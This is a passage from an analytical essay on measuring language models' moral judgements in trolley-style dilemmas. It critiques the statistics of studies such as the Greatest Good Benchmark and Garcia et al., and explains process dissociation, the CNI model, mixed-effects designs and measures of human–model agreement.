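*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models from seven companies on the nine statements. A model's answer can depend on which options the question mentions and in what order, and the original form labels only 1, 4 and 7. The researchers therefore wrote six sets of instructions that list all seven options. Some use words alone and others pair words with numbers, and some reverse the order or make 7 mean "strongly disagree". Averaging the answers across the six sets should roughly cancel any tendency to pick the first option or the highest number.

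Each model received each of the nine statements ten times under each of six sets of instructions, for a total of 540 calls per model. The temperature was 0.5, and the model had to reason in writing before it answered. GPT-3.5 then converted each reply to a number. Fifteen models and two subscales gave 30 averages. The researchers discarded five of them because the model's answers varied too much, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on the same statement.

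| | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | **3.31** | **3.65** |
| GPT-4 | 2.04 | 3.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.03 | 4.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.97 | 3.13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.12 | 4.43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.53 | 3.15 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1.65 | 5.82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 2.42 | 6.14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.02 | 4.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | discarded | 5.49 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.11 | 4.21 |
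| Mistral 7B | 3.22 | 5.58 |
| Yi 34B | discarded | 4.63 |
| Yi 6B | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Falcon 40B | discarded | discarded |
| Falcon 7B | discarded | 5.84 |

On instrumental harm, nine of the 11 usable scores were significantly below the human average. Mistral 7B did not differ from people, and Yi 6B scored higher. On impartial beneficence, ten of the 14 usable scores were significantly above the human average. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B did not differ from people, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower.

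Only five of the 15 models were significantly below people on instrumental harm and significantly above them on impartial beneficence. Marraffini and colleagues therefore overstate how common the combination was when they describe an "artificial morality" that strongly rejects instrumental harm and strongly endorses impartial beneficence. Two of the five, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral, scored barely above the midpoint on impartial beneficence. The strongest endorsements of it came mainly from small models, as the researchers also point out. The most capable models in the set, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all rejected instrumental harm more than people did and endorsed impartial beneficence no more than people did, so by this scale they were less utilitarian than the average person.

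The researchers checked whether the results depended on these particular nine statements. GPT-4 wrote 110 new ones, three experts in utilitarianism rated them, and 90 remained after corrections. Nine of the models then answered the new statements. For 17 of the 18 averages, the difference from the original was less than one point, a statistically significant result. One point is a wide margin, though, given that Claude 3 Opus differs from people on instrumental harm by a third of a point. The researchers did not give the new statements to people, so there is no human average to compare with.

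Other features of the design could have raised or lowered the scores. All nine statements are worded so that agreeing counts as utilitarian. The six sets of instructions reverse the answer options but never the statements, so a model that tends to agree with any earnest moral claim would score high whatever its view. Refusals could have lowered the scores, because GPT-3.5 recorded a 0 when a model declined to judge. Marraffini and colleagues report averaging all 540 replies and don't mention removing the zeros. If the zeros stayed in, each refusal lowered the average more than the strongest possible disagreement would have, and refusals seem more likely for a statement about torture than for one about charity.

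A model's agreement with a statement about giving up a leg or a kidney also means less than a person's, because the model has neither. But people can also agree without giving anything up. In the last of the 2015 studies, people who favoured the greater good in imaginary cases were no more likely to give away part of a real $1 bonus.

All 15 models date from 2023 or 2024, so these scores describe older models. If the difference between small and large models carried over to newer ones, today's models would score low on instrumental harm and near or below people on impartial beneficence. That is a guess, since post-training has changed a good deal since then. The scale also can't measure a personal–impersonal gap, because none of its statements contrasts pushing someone with pulling a lever. A model that firmly rejects collateral damage might reject both sacrifices equally.

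### Process dissociation

Ordinary sacrificial dilemmas have another weakness, even when they are used only to measure how people weigh harm against benefit. Each "yes" counts both as support for the better outcome and as rejection of the rule against causing harm, so the two concerns can't be measured separately. Someone who cares deeply about both and someone who cares about neither could each approve half the time.

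Process dissociation measures utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately. Psychologists developed it in memory research, and Conway and Gawronski (2013) adapted it to moral dilemmas in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*. It adds a second version of each dilemma in which the harm no longer brings the better outcome. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes a set of ten dilemmas with two versions each. In the usual version of the crying-baby case, soldiers will murder the townspeople unless someone smothers the baby. This version is called "incongruent" because the rule against killing and the better outcome favour different answers. In the "congruent" version, the soldiers will only force the townspeople to do hard labour, so the rule and the outcome both favour sparing the baby.

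The method assumes that each answer comes about in one of three ways:

- With probability U, the outcome decides. The person approves the harm if it brings the better outcome and rejects it if it doesn't.
- If the outcome doesn't decide, the rule against harm does so with probability D, and the person rejects the harm in both versions.
- If neither decides, the person approves the harm in both versions.

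Let p1 be the share of harms a person rejects when the harm doesn't bring the better outcome, and p2 the share when it does. Then

p1 = U + (1 − U) × D

p2 = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U = p1 − p2, and rearranging the second gives D = p2 / (1 − U). U is usually called the utilitarian inclination and D the deontological inclination.

The numbers below are invented, but they show how much an ordinary endorsement rate can hide.

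| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| p1: rejects the harm when it doesn't bring the better outcome | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| p2: rejects the harm when it does | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Endorsement rate in the usual version (1 − p2) | 45% | 40% |
| U | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.79 | 0.97 |

A researcher who used only the usual version would find that the model approves of fewer sacrifices and call it less utilitarian. In fact it scores higher than the people on both inclinations. It distinguishes more sharply between harms that help and harms that don't, and when the outcome doesn't settle the matter it almost always rejects the harm. Its endorsement rate is lower only because the difference in D outweighs the difference in U. (Real people can score well below the invented ones. In *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, from 2025, the averages were 0.19 for U and 0.47 for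 D.)

Greene's original dilemmas don't allow this calculation, because their useful and pointless harms come from different stories, not from two versions of the same one.

Some evidence suggests that U and D can change separately. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task lowered U without changing D, while encouraging empathy raised D without changing U. Conway has since acknowledged that effects of mental load don't replicate very reliably. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued from either deontological or utilitarian principles. People's D rose after they talked with the deontological version, while their U didn't change significantly. After they talked with the utilitarian version, U rose and D stayed the same.

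The defenders' second reply to Kahane also relies on process dissociation. Conway and colleagues repeated many of his tests and got similar results with ordinary scoring. When they estimated U and D separately, antisocial traits went with a lower D rather than a higher U. Conway writes in the symposium that people with these traits also score somewhat lower on U. They approve of the push because they are less reluctant to harm someone, and they are no more interested than others in saving the five. People who care a lot about being moral tend to score high on both inclinations. This mostly doesn't show up in their answers to ordinary dilemmas, for the same reason that the invented model's higher U doesn't.

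This answers the charge that approving of sacrifices is mostly a sign of callousness, but it doesn't answer Kahane's main objection. U measures whether people prefer the better outcome when choosing between one stranger and several. Kahane and colleagues point out that people can hold this preference without sacrificing anything themselves or treating distant strangers like family. Many people who would never give away a tenth of their income still think it's better to save five people than one.

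The names of the utilitarian (U) and deontological (D) scores can also mislead. In *Is it fair to kill one to save five*, Conway et al. (2024) warn that the scores describe patterns of answers, not philosophical commitments or mental mechanisms. *Social class and moral judgment*, from the same year, suggests calling them "outcome-maximization" and "harm rejection" tendencies. Those names would also suit language models better, since a researcher can compute U and D for a model without deciding whether it holds any principles.

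The method also assumes that a respondent considers the outcome first and applies the rule only when the outcome doesn't decide the answer. The answers don't show that this order is right. If the rule came first, D would equal p2, and U would be (p1 − p2) / (1 − p2). The people in the example would have a D of 0.55 and a U of 0.67, and the model would have 0.60 and 0.95. The model still scores higher on both, but the scores change a great deal, so comparisons between groups are more meaningful than the scores themselves.

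A further problem is that models' answers can be almost uniform, and D means very little for a model that almost always follows the outcome. If a model rejects 99% of the harms that don't help and 1% of those that do, its U is 0.98 and its D is 0.50. If it rejects 3% of the helpful harms instead of 1%, its D jumps to 0.75. If it always follows the outcome, its U is 1 and its D is zero divided by zero.

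### Consequences, norms and inaction

A model that rejects every harm in both versions gets a U of 0 and a D of 1, the scores of a perfect deontologist, even if it is only biased toward inaction.

The CNI model, which Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, introduced in 2017, is meant to separate that preference from a rule against harm. It has three parameters:

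- **C**, sensitivity to consequences, is the probability that the outcome decides the answer.
- **N**, sensitivity to moral norms, is the probability that a norm decides when the outcome doesn't.
- **I**, general preference for inaction, is the probability of doing nothing when neither the outcome nor a norm decides. A value of 0.5 means no preference either way.

Two versions of each dilemma are not enough to estimate three parameters, so the CNI model uses four, also varying whether acting would harm or save the victim. The table below shows how the crying-baby case could be adapted. Each column shows what someone would do if that column's factor alone determined their choice.

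| Version | Consequences | Norms | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| You could smother the baby. Otherwise soldiers will kill the townspeople. | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| You could smother the baby. Otherwise soldiers will make the townspeople do hard labour. | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| A neighbour is about to smother the baby and you could stop him. If the baby lives, soldiers will kill the townspeople. | Don't act | Act | Don't act |
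| A neighbour is about to smother the baby and you could stop him. If the baby lives, soldiers will make the townspeople do hard labour. | Act | Act | Don't act |

Someone who follows the norm against killing leaves the baby alone in the first two versions but steps in to save it in the last two, while someone who prefers not to get involved does nothing in all four. Process dissociation uses only the first two versions, so it can't distinguish between these people.

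Suppose that C is 0.3, N is 0.4 and I is 0.6. In the first version, a person acts if the outcome determines their choice, which happens 30% of the time. They also act if neither the outcome nor the norm determines it and there is no pull towards inaction, which adds 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. So the model predicts that this person will smother the baby 47% of the time. In the third version, the norm favours acting and the outcome doesn't, so the prediction is 0.7 × 0.4 plus the same 17%, or 45%. Researchers start with the answers to all four versions and look for the three values that best fit them.

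The extra parameter, which measures a general preference for inaction, matters for some claims about human psychology. Some studies found that people who think more analytically approve of more sacrifices, which appears to support the dual-process account. Conway reports that Gawronski and colleagues argued that such people may be less hesitant to act but no more concerned about outcomes than others. The parameter is at least as useful for language models, because a model biased toward inaction would reject both the switch and the push. Researchers have already fitted the CNI model to groups of language models.

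The CNI model also has weaknesses. Like process dissociation, it assumes a fixed order, in this case consequences first, then norms, then inaction. It also assumes that the person answering agrees with the researcher about which outcome is better and what the norm requires. Someone who thinks years of forced labour for a whole town are worse than one death might smother the baby in the second version because of the outcome, but the model would count her answer as evidence that she ignores outcomes. *Social class and moral judgment* makes the general point about process dissociation that people bring their own assumptions to a story, so researchers may misread their answers when scoring them.

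Kahane's objection to U also applies to C, because being sensitive to how many strangers die is not the same as caring about everyone equally.

The original set of dilemmas was also too small to give reliable estimates for a single person, so researchers could compare groups but not individuals. Putting the same dilemmas to a language model hundreds of times doesn't solve this problem, because the set still contains too few dilemmas.

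## Whether models respond more strongly than people to personal harm

The idea that language models respond more strongly than people to personal harm comes from the first stage of a study by Garcia and colleagues. They mainly wanted to know whether people can tell a model's moral judgements from a person's, and which they agree with more, so they first collected judgements from both. They drew different conclusions from this first stage in their preprint, posted in October 2024, and in the final paper, published in the journal PLOS ONE in August 2026.

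### How the researchers collected the answers

The 30 people came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Their average age was 34, and 87% lived in the UK and the rest in the US. Each person responded to 60 scenarios from the 2004 brain-imaging study by Greene's group. Some scenarios posed non-moral questions, such as whether it is appropriate to wait for a promotion before buying a new computer, and the rest were impersonal or personal dilemmas. For each scenario, people answered yes or no and justified their answer in their own words.

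The researchers asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 the same questions 30 times each, at a temperature of 0.7, and removed every answer that did not settle on yes or no. They did not preregister the study, so they had not committed to a particular analysis in advance.

The researchers compared approval of the impersonal and personal dilemmas, separately for people and for each model, to see how much personal harm mattered.

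| | t | d | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.8 | 0.69 | 5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 10.05 | 2.23 | 165 million |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.28 | 12.11 | about 10^26 |

The t value is the gap divided by its standard error, which is roughly how far off the estimate would typically be by chance. With 30 respondents, a t above about 2 is statistically significant if the researchers make only one comparison. Cohen's d is the gap divided by the standard deviation of respondents' individual endorsement rates, which measures how much respondents differ from one another. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large, so a d of 12.11 looks like an extraordinary reaction to personal harm.

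### Two accounts of the same figures

The test statistics are the same in the preprint and the published paper, but the conclusions differ. According to the preprint, people showed no significant gap between impersonal and personal dilemmas, the models showed a large one, and the models were more utilitarian than people. According to the published paper, people did show the gap, the models were "no more utilitarian" than people, and text-davinci-003 was less utilitarian than people on the personal dilemmas.

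The published paper is right about people's gap. If there were no gap, about 0.9% of studies of this size would produce a t of 2.8 or more in either direction. Garcia and colleagues compared three kinds of scenario with one another, and the usual correction for three comparisons triples that figure to about 2.7%, still below the conventional limit of 5%.

It's harder to check which version is right about how utilitarian the models were. One of the paper's tables is titled as showing endorsement rates but contains only test statistics. The rates appear in a chart without printed values, and the paper reports no test of whether the models' rates differed from people's. Its discussion of limitations calls text-davinci-002 "more utilitarian" without making clear whether that means more than people or only more than text-davinci-003.

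The abstract of the published paper no longer mentions the models' sensitivity to personal harm. The discussion still includes a weaker claim, that departures from utilitarian answers "may even be more pronounced" in GPT-3.5 than in people.

The original claim is true only if people and models both approve less of personal harm and the gap is larger for models. The personal nature of the harm must also cause the gap, and the result must hold for models other than these two. The evidence is much better for some of these conditions than for others.

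### Whether each group has a gap

The Bayes factor of 5 for people is fairly modest evidence, since Bago and colleagues required 10 before calling evidence strong. But people's lower approval of the push is one of the most reliable findings in moral psychology. Awad and colleagues found it in all 42 countries they analysed, using data from the Moral Machine website. There is little reason to doubt that these 30 people shared it.

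The models' gaps, judged by their t values, are much more certain than people's only in a narrow sense, because the test accounts for chance variation between calls but ignores variation between dilemmas. Suppose a model almost always gives the same answer to the same dilemma, and its usual answer is yes to 12 of 20 impersonal dilemmas and 9 of 20 personal ones, a gap of 15 points. If researchers make 30 calls per dilemma and treat each call as a respondent, t will be enormous because the model's answers to each dilemma hardly vary.

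The model's results were 12 out of 20 in one set and 9 out of 20 in the other, a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap could easily have vanished if two or three of the dilemmas had been different. If we treat the dilemmas as a sample from all those the researchers might have used, the standard error of the gap is about 16 points, and t is about 1.

The t of 49.28 shows that text-davinci-003 approved less often in Greene's personal set than in his impersonal set, and that the difference wasn't due to chance in sampling its replies. It doesn't show that the model would do the same with a new set of dilemmas. People's t of 2.8 has the same limitation, since it supports a conclusion about other people but not about other dilemmas. Making 3,000 calls per dilemma instead of 30 would make the model's t about ten times larger, but the result would still cover only the same 60 scenarios.

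### Whether the models' gap is larger

The obvious test is to subtract people's gap from the model's gap and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The published paper doesn't report this test. It gives one contrast for people and one for each model, and the preprint relies on the same three contrasts. The preprint finds a significant gap in the models and no significant gap in people, but this doesn't establish that the gaps differ. A 15-point gap can be significant in one group and a 14-point gap not significant in another because the second group's answers are noisier.

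Comparing the d values doesn't work either, because d depends as much on the spread as on the gap. The figures below are invented.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement rate, impersonal | 60% | 60% |
| Endorsement rate, personal | 45% | 45% |
| Gap | 15 points | 15 points |
| Spread between respondents | 22 points | 1.25 points |
| d | 0.7 | 12 |

The people and the model respond to personal harm in exactly the same way, but the model's d is about 17 times larger. Garcia and colleagues found similar d values for people and for text-davinci-003, so their d values are compatible with no difference in the gap.

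The spread also means something different in the two groups. Among people, it arises because some approve of many sacrifices and others of almost none. For the model, the researchers collected 30 answers to every scenario and had to group them into 30 imaginary participants. This grouping is arbitrary, since the seventh answer about the footbridge has no particular connection to the seventh answer about the crying baby. The spread between these imaginary participants is therefore only the randomness of sampling, averaged over many scenarios.

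It therefore depends partly on the temperature the researchers chose. Suppose the model that usually says yes to 12 of 20 impersonal dilemmas and 9 of 20 personal ones departs from its usual answer 10% of the time at a temperature of 1.

| Temperature | Gap | Spread | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 points | 6.7 points | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 13.8 points | 4.5 points | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 15.0 points | 0.09 points | 163 |

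The gap grows by 3 points from the top row to the bottom one, while d grows about ninetyfold. In a real study at a temperature of 0.2, all 1,200 answers would probably match the usual one, so the spread would be zero and d would be undefined. A researcher could therefore make a model look sensitive to personal harm by lowering the temperature.

No gap can exceed 100 points, so a d of 12.11 means that the spread for text-davinci-003 was at most about 8 points. The estimate of people's gap is imprecise. With a t of 2.8, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 1.75 times the estimate. If people's estimated gap was 15 points, the interval is about 4 to 26 points, and text-davinci-003's gap would have to be roughly 26 points to be significantly larger than people's.

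The model text-davinci-003 may well have responded more strongly than people to personal harm. The preprint says it was much more likely to approve of the action in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones, and the published paper says it approved less than people did in personal ones. If it approved of impersonal sacrifices at least as often as people, the gap between its impersonal and personal approval must have been larger than theirs. The case for text-davinci-002 is weaker. The paper says people and this model leaned the same way, and the model's larger effect size (d) may only reflect a smaller spread in its answers.

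### Whether personal harm causes the difference

Even if text-davinci-003 did have the larger gap, personal harm might not be the cause, because the personal and impersonal dilemmas in Greene's sets are different stories. McGuire and colleagues showed that a few personal dilemmas with no good reason for the harm had distorted Greene's reaction times, and similar cases are still in use. One of the 60 scenarios asks whether to leave a man in need of help by the roadside to protect your car's leather upholstery. Another, about killing your oldest son to save your husband and other children, involves family as well as personal harm. Text-davinci-002 answered no, with the explanation that killing "even your own child" is never appropriate. A model could reject both options because one is selfish and the other violates parental duty, without being especially sensitive to personal harm.

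Unmatched dilemmas can even make a respondent with no gap between personal and impersonal dilemmas look more sensitive to personal harm than people are. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet dilemmas that Iranian participants had answered in earlier studies. Four of these dilemmas were answered by 610 people, who read them in Persian, English or Arabic. Across the three languages, 41% said they would push the man off the footbridge, but only 15% would keep the money from a lost wallet, 22% would lie on a résumé, and 35% would meet a judge socially to help win a case.

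The last three dilemmas are impersonal by Greene's 2001 definition because none involves serious bodily harm, and the wallet dilemma comes from his impersonal set. People's average for the impersonal dilemmas is 24%, so their personal–impersonal gap is minus 17 points. Both models said no to all four dilemmas, so their gap is zero. By this measure, the models are 17 points more sensitive to personal harm than people, even though their answers didn't differ between personal and impersonal dilemmas.

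A fairer comparison uses direct and indirect harm within the same story, which some of Barabadi and colleagues' scenarios allow. In the ventilator scenario, for instance, a hospital director can save five patients by taking a young man off a ventilator, or by sharing his oxygen supply so that he eventually dies. In the company scenario, rebels will kill everyone unless someone shoots an employee or hands him over to smugglers, who will cause his death. People and models rated how moral each option was, from 1 to 7. The table below shows the rating for indirect harm minus the rating for direct harm, so a positive number means indirect harm was rated as more moral. The figures for people are averages calculated from the published distributions of their ratings.

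| Scenario | People (in Persian) | People (in English) | ChatGPT | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Car crash | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | −3 |
| Company | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensive care | 0.6 | −0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Torture | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.7** | **0.7** | **1.4** | **0.4** |

ChatGPT preferred indirect harm more strongly than people did, and Claude preferred it less strongly. Both differences are smaller than the differences between scenarios. Most of the gap between ChatGPT and people comes from the intensive care scenario, in which ChatGPT gave the lowest possible rating to taking a comatose patient's organs to save five others. People were divided about taking the organs, and those who answered in English rated it slightly higher than the indirect alternative.

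This evidence is weak because there are only five scenarios and one answer per model. The options within a scenario also aren't perfectly matched. In the car crash, the driver can run over an elderly woman or hit another car and kill its driver, and the second isn't obviously less direct. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that models in general react more strongly than people to personal harm when the rest of the story stays the same.

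An aversion to acting is another possible cause. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared action and omission versions of the same stories and found that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The paper criticises that study for using only 13 pairs of stories and few model families.

A bias toward inaction doesn't explain a gap between the switch and push dilemmas, since both require acting. It could explain part of a gap between Greene's sets, where "yes" doesn't always mean acting. In the roadside case, for example, the man suffers because the driver does nothing. If one set contains more cases like this than the other, a model with a strong bias toward inaction will respond differently to the two sets for reasons unrelated to whether the harm is personal.

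### Whether the result holds for other models

OpenAI has withdrawn the original models, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them. Garcia and colleagues call their results a "snapshot" of one generation of models and recommend testing newer ones.

Language models still seem to approve less of harm when it is personal. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven of eight models, including GPT-5, would throw the switch, while the eighth, Mistral, declined to choose. Six models refused to push the man, Mistral again declined to choose, and only Google's Gemini approved of pushing. GPT-5 justified the switch as minimising total harm and rejected the push as direct, intentional killing. If Mistral is counted as not approving, the models approved of the switch in 88% of cases and of the push in 13%. This gap of 75 points is about twice the 38 points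 that Tamura and colleagues found among people in Japan.

These results don't show that the models are twice as sensitive. When a model nearly always gives the same reply, a single answer from it is like a majority verdict. If we replaced the Japanese participants' answers with their majority verdict, they would approve of the switch and reject the push, and their gap would rise from 38 points to 100. A model that approved of the push 45% of the time would usually appear in such a survey as a plain "no". The comparison also relies on the two best-known dilemmas, and the models' training text may include many discussions of them. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* concludes that the models reproduced the moral significance of personal force and intention, but the two answers can't separate those factors because the switch and footbridge cases also differ in several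 other ways.

Later models also differ from one another. Keshmirian and colleagues had six of them rate personal dilemmas ten times each, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). GPT-4.1 was the strictest, averaging 2.66. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was the most permissive, averaging 3.56, and differed significantly from all the others. All six leaned towards rejecting the harm, but ratings of personal dilemmas alone don't show how much each model's ratings differed between personal and impersonal dilemmas.

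Different versions of the same model don't always agree. Barabadi and colleagues found that ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 5 made the same choice 82% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 only 71% of the time. Some of this disagreement may be random, since the researchers counted a single answer as a model's position. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to expect a gap measured in two models from 2022 to be the same size in their successors. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so the size of the gap in later models is unknown.

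### How to test the claim properly

A better experiment would have people and models judge the same stories, each in an impersonal and a personal version with the same victims, benefit and question. The main result would be how much more approval falls from the impersonal to the personal version for models than for people, in percentage points. For example, if people's approval falls from 65% to 27% and a model's falls from 90% to 30%, the drops are 38 and 60 points, so the model's is 22 points larger. This difference doesn't change merely because one group's answers are more uniform.

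To decide whether 22 points could be chance, the researchers need to account for the stories as well as the respondents. A mixed model does this. It is a regression that estimates some effects for the whole dataset and lets others vary from one story or person to the next. For yes-or-no answers, it could take the form

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × P + c × M + k × P × M + story and respondent effects

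P is 1 for a personal version and 0 for an impersonal one, and M is 1 for the language model and 0 for people. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The terms have the following meanings:

- **a** is people's approval of the impersonal versions.
- **b** is how much people's approval changes when the harm becomes personal.
- **c** is how far the model differs from people on the impersonal versions.
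- **k** is the difference between the model's reaction to personal harm and people's. If it is negative, the model reacts more strongly.

The whole question of greater sensitivity is about k, which statisticians call an interaction. The separate contrasts for people and models don't estimate it.

The story effects let both approval and the effect of personal harm vary between stories. They should also let the difference between people and the model vary, because a model may approve less readily in a story about organ theft than in one about car crashes. The analysis should also allow each person a different level of approval and a different reaction to personal harm. Calls to a single model don't need this, because they aren't different individuals. If the claim is about models in general, the study needs many models, and the analysis should allow each a different reaction.

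Keshmirian and colleagues used roughly this kind of regression to study what happens when copies of a model discuss a dilemma. They compared models working alone with models in groups, on personal and impersonal dilemmas, and included the interaction between the two factors. Replacing "alone or in a group" with "person or model" would turn their analysis into a test of Garcia and colleagues' claim. Their regression let the average rating vary by dilemma but not the effect of discussion, so their standard errors may be too small. A new study should let the difference between people and models vary by dilemma too.

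Treating stories as a sample also shows where to spend the effort. Suppose that a model's gap varies between stories with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the model is evenly split on each version. These are the standard errors of its average gap:

| Stories | Calls per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 6.3 points |
| 20 | 3,000 | 5.6 points |
| 80 | 30 | 3.1 points |

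Writing four times as many stories halves the error in the estimate, while making a hundred times as many calls to the model barely reduces it. Studies of models tend to use many calls but few matched stories, perhaps because calls are easier to make than good matched stories are to write.

Whether models respond more strongly than people can depend on whether the change in approval is measured in log-odds or percentage points. Suppose that personal harm lowers people's approval from 65% to 27% and a model's from 95% to 57%. Both drops are 38 points, but in log-odds the people's drop is about 1.6 and the model's is about 2.7, because the same change in points is larger in log-odds when it starts near 100%. The model's response would therefore be stronger in the regression but equal to people's in a comparison of percentages. Both scales are valid, so researchers should choose one as the main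 measure before they collect any answers, and publish the four approval rates so that readers can check the other.

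## What counts as agreement between people and models

Studies that compare models with people often conclude that the two are "aligned" or "misaligned". Agreement can mean at least five different things, and most studies measure only one or two of them:

- **The same majority verdict:** most people approve of a sacrifice and the model approves in most of its replies, or both mostly reject it.
- **Similar endorsement rates:** if 60% of people approve, the model approves in about 60% of its replies.
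- **The same ranking of dilemmas:** the sacrifices that people approve of most are also the ones the model approves of most, whatever the rates are.
- **The same spread of opinion:** the model's replies differ from one another about as much as people's answers do.
- **The same direction of change:** when a detail of a dilemma changes and people become more willing to approve, the model does too.

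In the invented example below, people and two models judge four dilemmas.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma 1 (impersonal) | 80% | 100% | 45% |
| Dilemma 2 (impersonal) | 60% | 100% | 35% |
| Dilemma 3 (personal) | 40% | 0% | 25% |
| Dilemma 4 (personal) | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Majority verdicts that match people's | | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Mean error | | 30 points | 20 points |
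| Correlation with people's rates | | 0.89 | 1 |
| Chance that two answers differ | 40% | 0% | 39.5% |
| Personal–impersonal gap | 40 points | 100 points | 20 points |

The mean error is the average absolute difference between the model's endorsement rate and people's. The correlation measures how closely the two sets of rates fit a straight line, even if the rates themselves differ. Model B's rates are exactly half of people's plus five points, so its correlation is perfect even though it rejects two sacrifices that most people approve of. The chance that two answers to the same dilemma differ is 2p(1 − p), where p is the endorsement rate for that dilemma. This chance is then averaged over the four dilemmas.

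Model A agrees perfectly with people on majority verdicts, while Model B does no better than chance. But Model B matches people better than Model A on each of the next three measures. Both models approve less when the harm is personal, as people do, but compared with the drop in people's approval, Model A's is two and a half times as large and Model B's is half as large. A model can also have a low mean error without responding to differences between the dilemmas. If it said "yes" half the time on every dilemma, its mean error would be 20 points, the same as Model B's and lower than Model A's.

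The best measure of agreement depends on what the model is for. If it replaces survey participants, its answers need to match people's in both rates and spread. The majority verdict matters more when someone asks a chatbot for advice, because they get only one answer. To test whether models are as sensitive as people to personal harm, the most important measure is how much their judgments change when the harm becomes personal. A model can match every majority verdict and still get the size of that change badly wrong.

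### Counting majority verdicts

Majority verdicts are easy to compare when a dilemma has two options, but with three, the majority's verdict may be unclear. Barabadi and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet a trolley case that 324 bilingual Iranian students had answered in an earlier study. The students could push a large stranger off a footbridge, throw a switch that would kill one worker, or do nothing. The results were 26.9% for pushing, 34% for the switch and 39.2% for doing nothing. Both models chose the switch.

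The models disagreed with people's most popular answer, which was to do nothing. But they agreed with the 61% of students who chose one of the two sacrifices, and with most of that group in preferring the switch to the push. The models chose the switch 100% of the time, compared with only about a third of people. Pushing would save five workers and the switch only three, so both models rejected the option that saved the most lives, which a simple count of "utilitarian" answers would not show.

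Both models answered no to the yes-or-no version of the footbridge case. So did most people who read it in Persian, where 37% said yes, and in English, where 35% did. Among those who read it in Arabic, 106 said yes and 105 said no, so the models disagreed with the majority there because of one person's answer.

A model's verdict can also match the majority's while a large minority of people disagree. In one of the hospital dilemmas, a director can save a severely ill son by moving him to a better-equipped hospital, where he will fatally infect nurses. Both models rejected the transfer, as did a small majority of people. But 47% of people would have moved their son, and the models' answers don't reflect their view.

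Close votes matter less when a study has many dilemmas, though the result can still be hard to interpret. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 cases from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online game in which players vote on whether to pull a lever. The first, the ordinary switch case, had 15.3 million votes by June 2025, 73% of them for pulling. Many of the others aren't sacrificial dilemmas. In one, players choose whether to save five people if doing so destroys the original *Mona Lisa*.

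When the prompt did not suggest a moral theory, the best models gave the majority's answer in 16 of the 27 cases (59%). This is hardly better than guessing, since someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 22% of the time. The public voted to pull the lever in at least 16 of the cases, so a program that always pulled it would have done as well as the best models or better. These results don't show that the models are good at predicting what people think, or show much about the models' attitude to sacrifice, since many of the cases involve no sacrifice.

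Ding and colleagues also used KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Each model gave only one answer to each case under each prompt, so its divergence from people is minus the natural logarithm of the share of people who gave that answer. In the switch case, this is 0.31 for pulling and 1.31 for not pulling. Even a model that always sided with the majority would score above zero wherever people disagreed, because a single answer can't match a divided set of responses.

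The average divergence between models and people was 0.76 without a moral theory in the prompt. It fell to 0.68 with instructions to be guided by fairness and equality, and rose to 0.82, the highest of any prompt, with instructions to be guided by utilitarianism. Yet utilitarian and virtue-ethics prompts produced the fewest contradictions between a model's answer and its explanation, at 5%.

### Comparing rates and rankings

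By calling a model repeatedly, researchers can compare endorsement rates instead of single answers. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) put 41 trolley cases and similar dilemmas to three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, an early reasoning model. They called each model at least 25 times per dilemma. They took the human rates from votes in the same online game and from older experiments.

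People intervened in 52% of cases on average and the models in 64%, from which the researchers conclude that GPT has a utilitarian bias. This difference is much less certain than one might expect from 20,498 replies, because there were only 41 dilemmas. The models also differed widely from one another. GPT-4 intervened in 79% of its replies and o3-mini in 76%. Judging from the published figures, GPT-3.5 intervened in about 54%, almost the same as the human rate.

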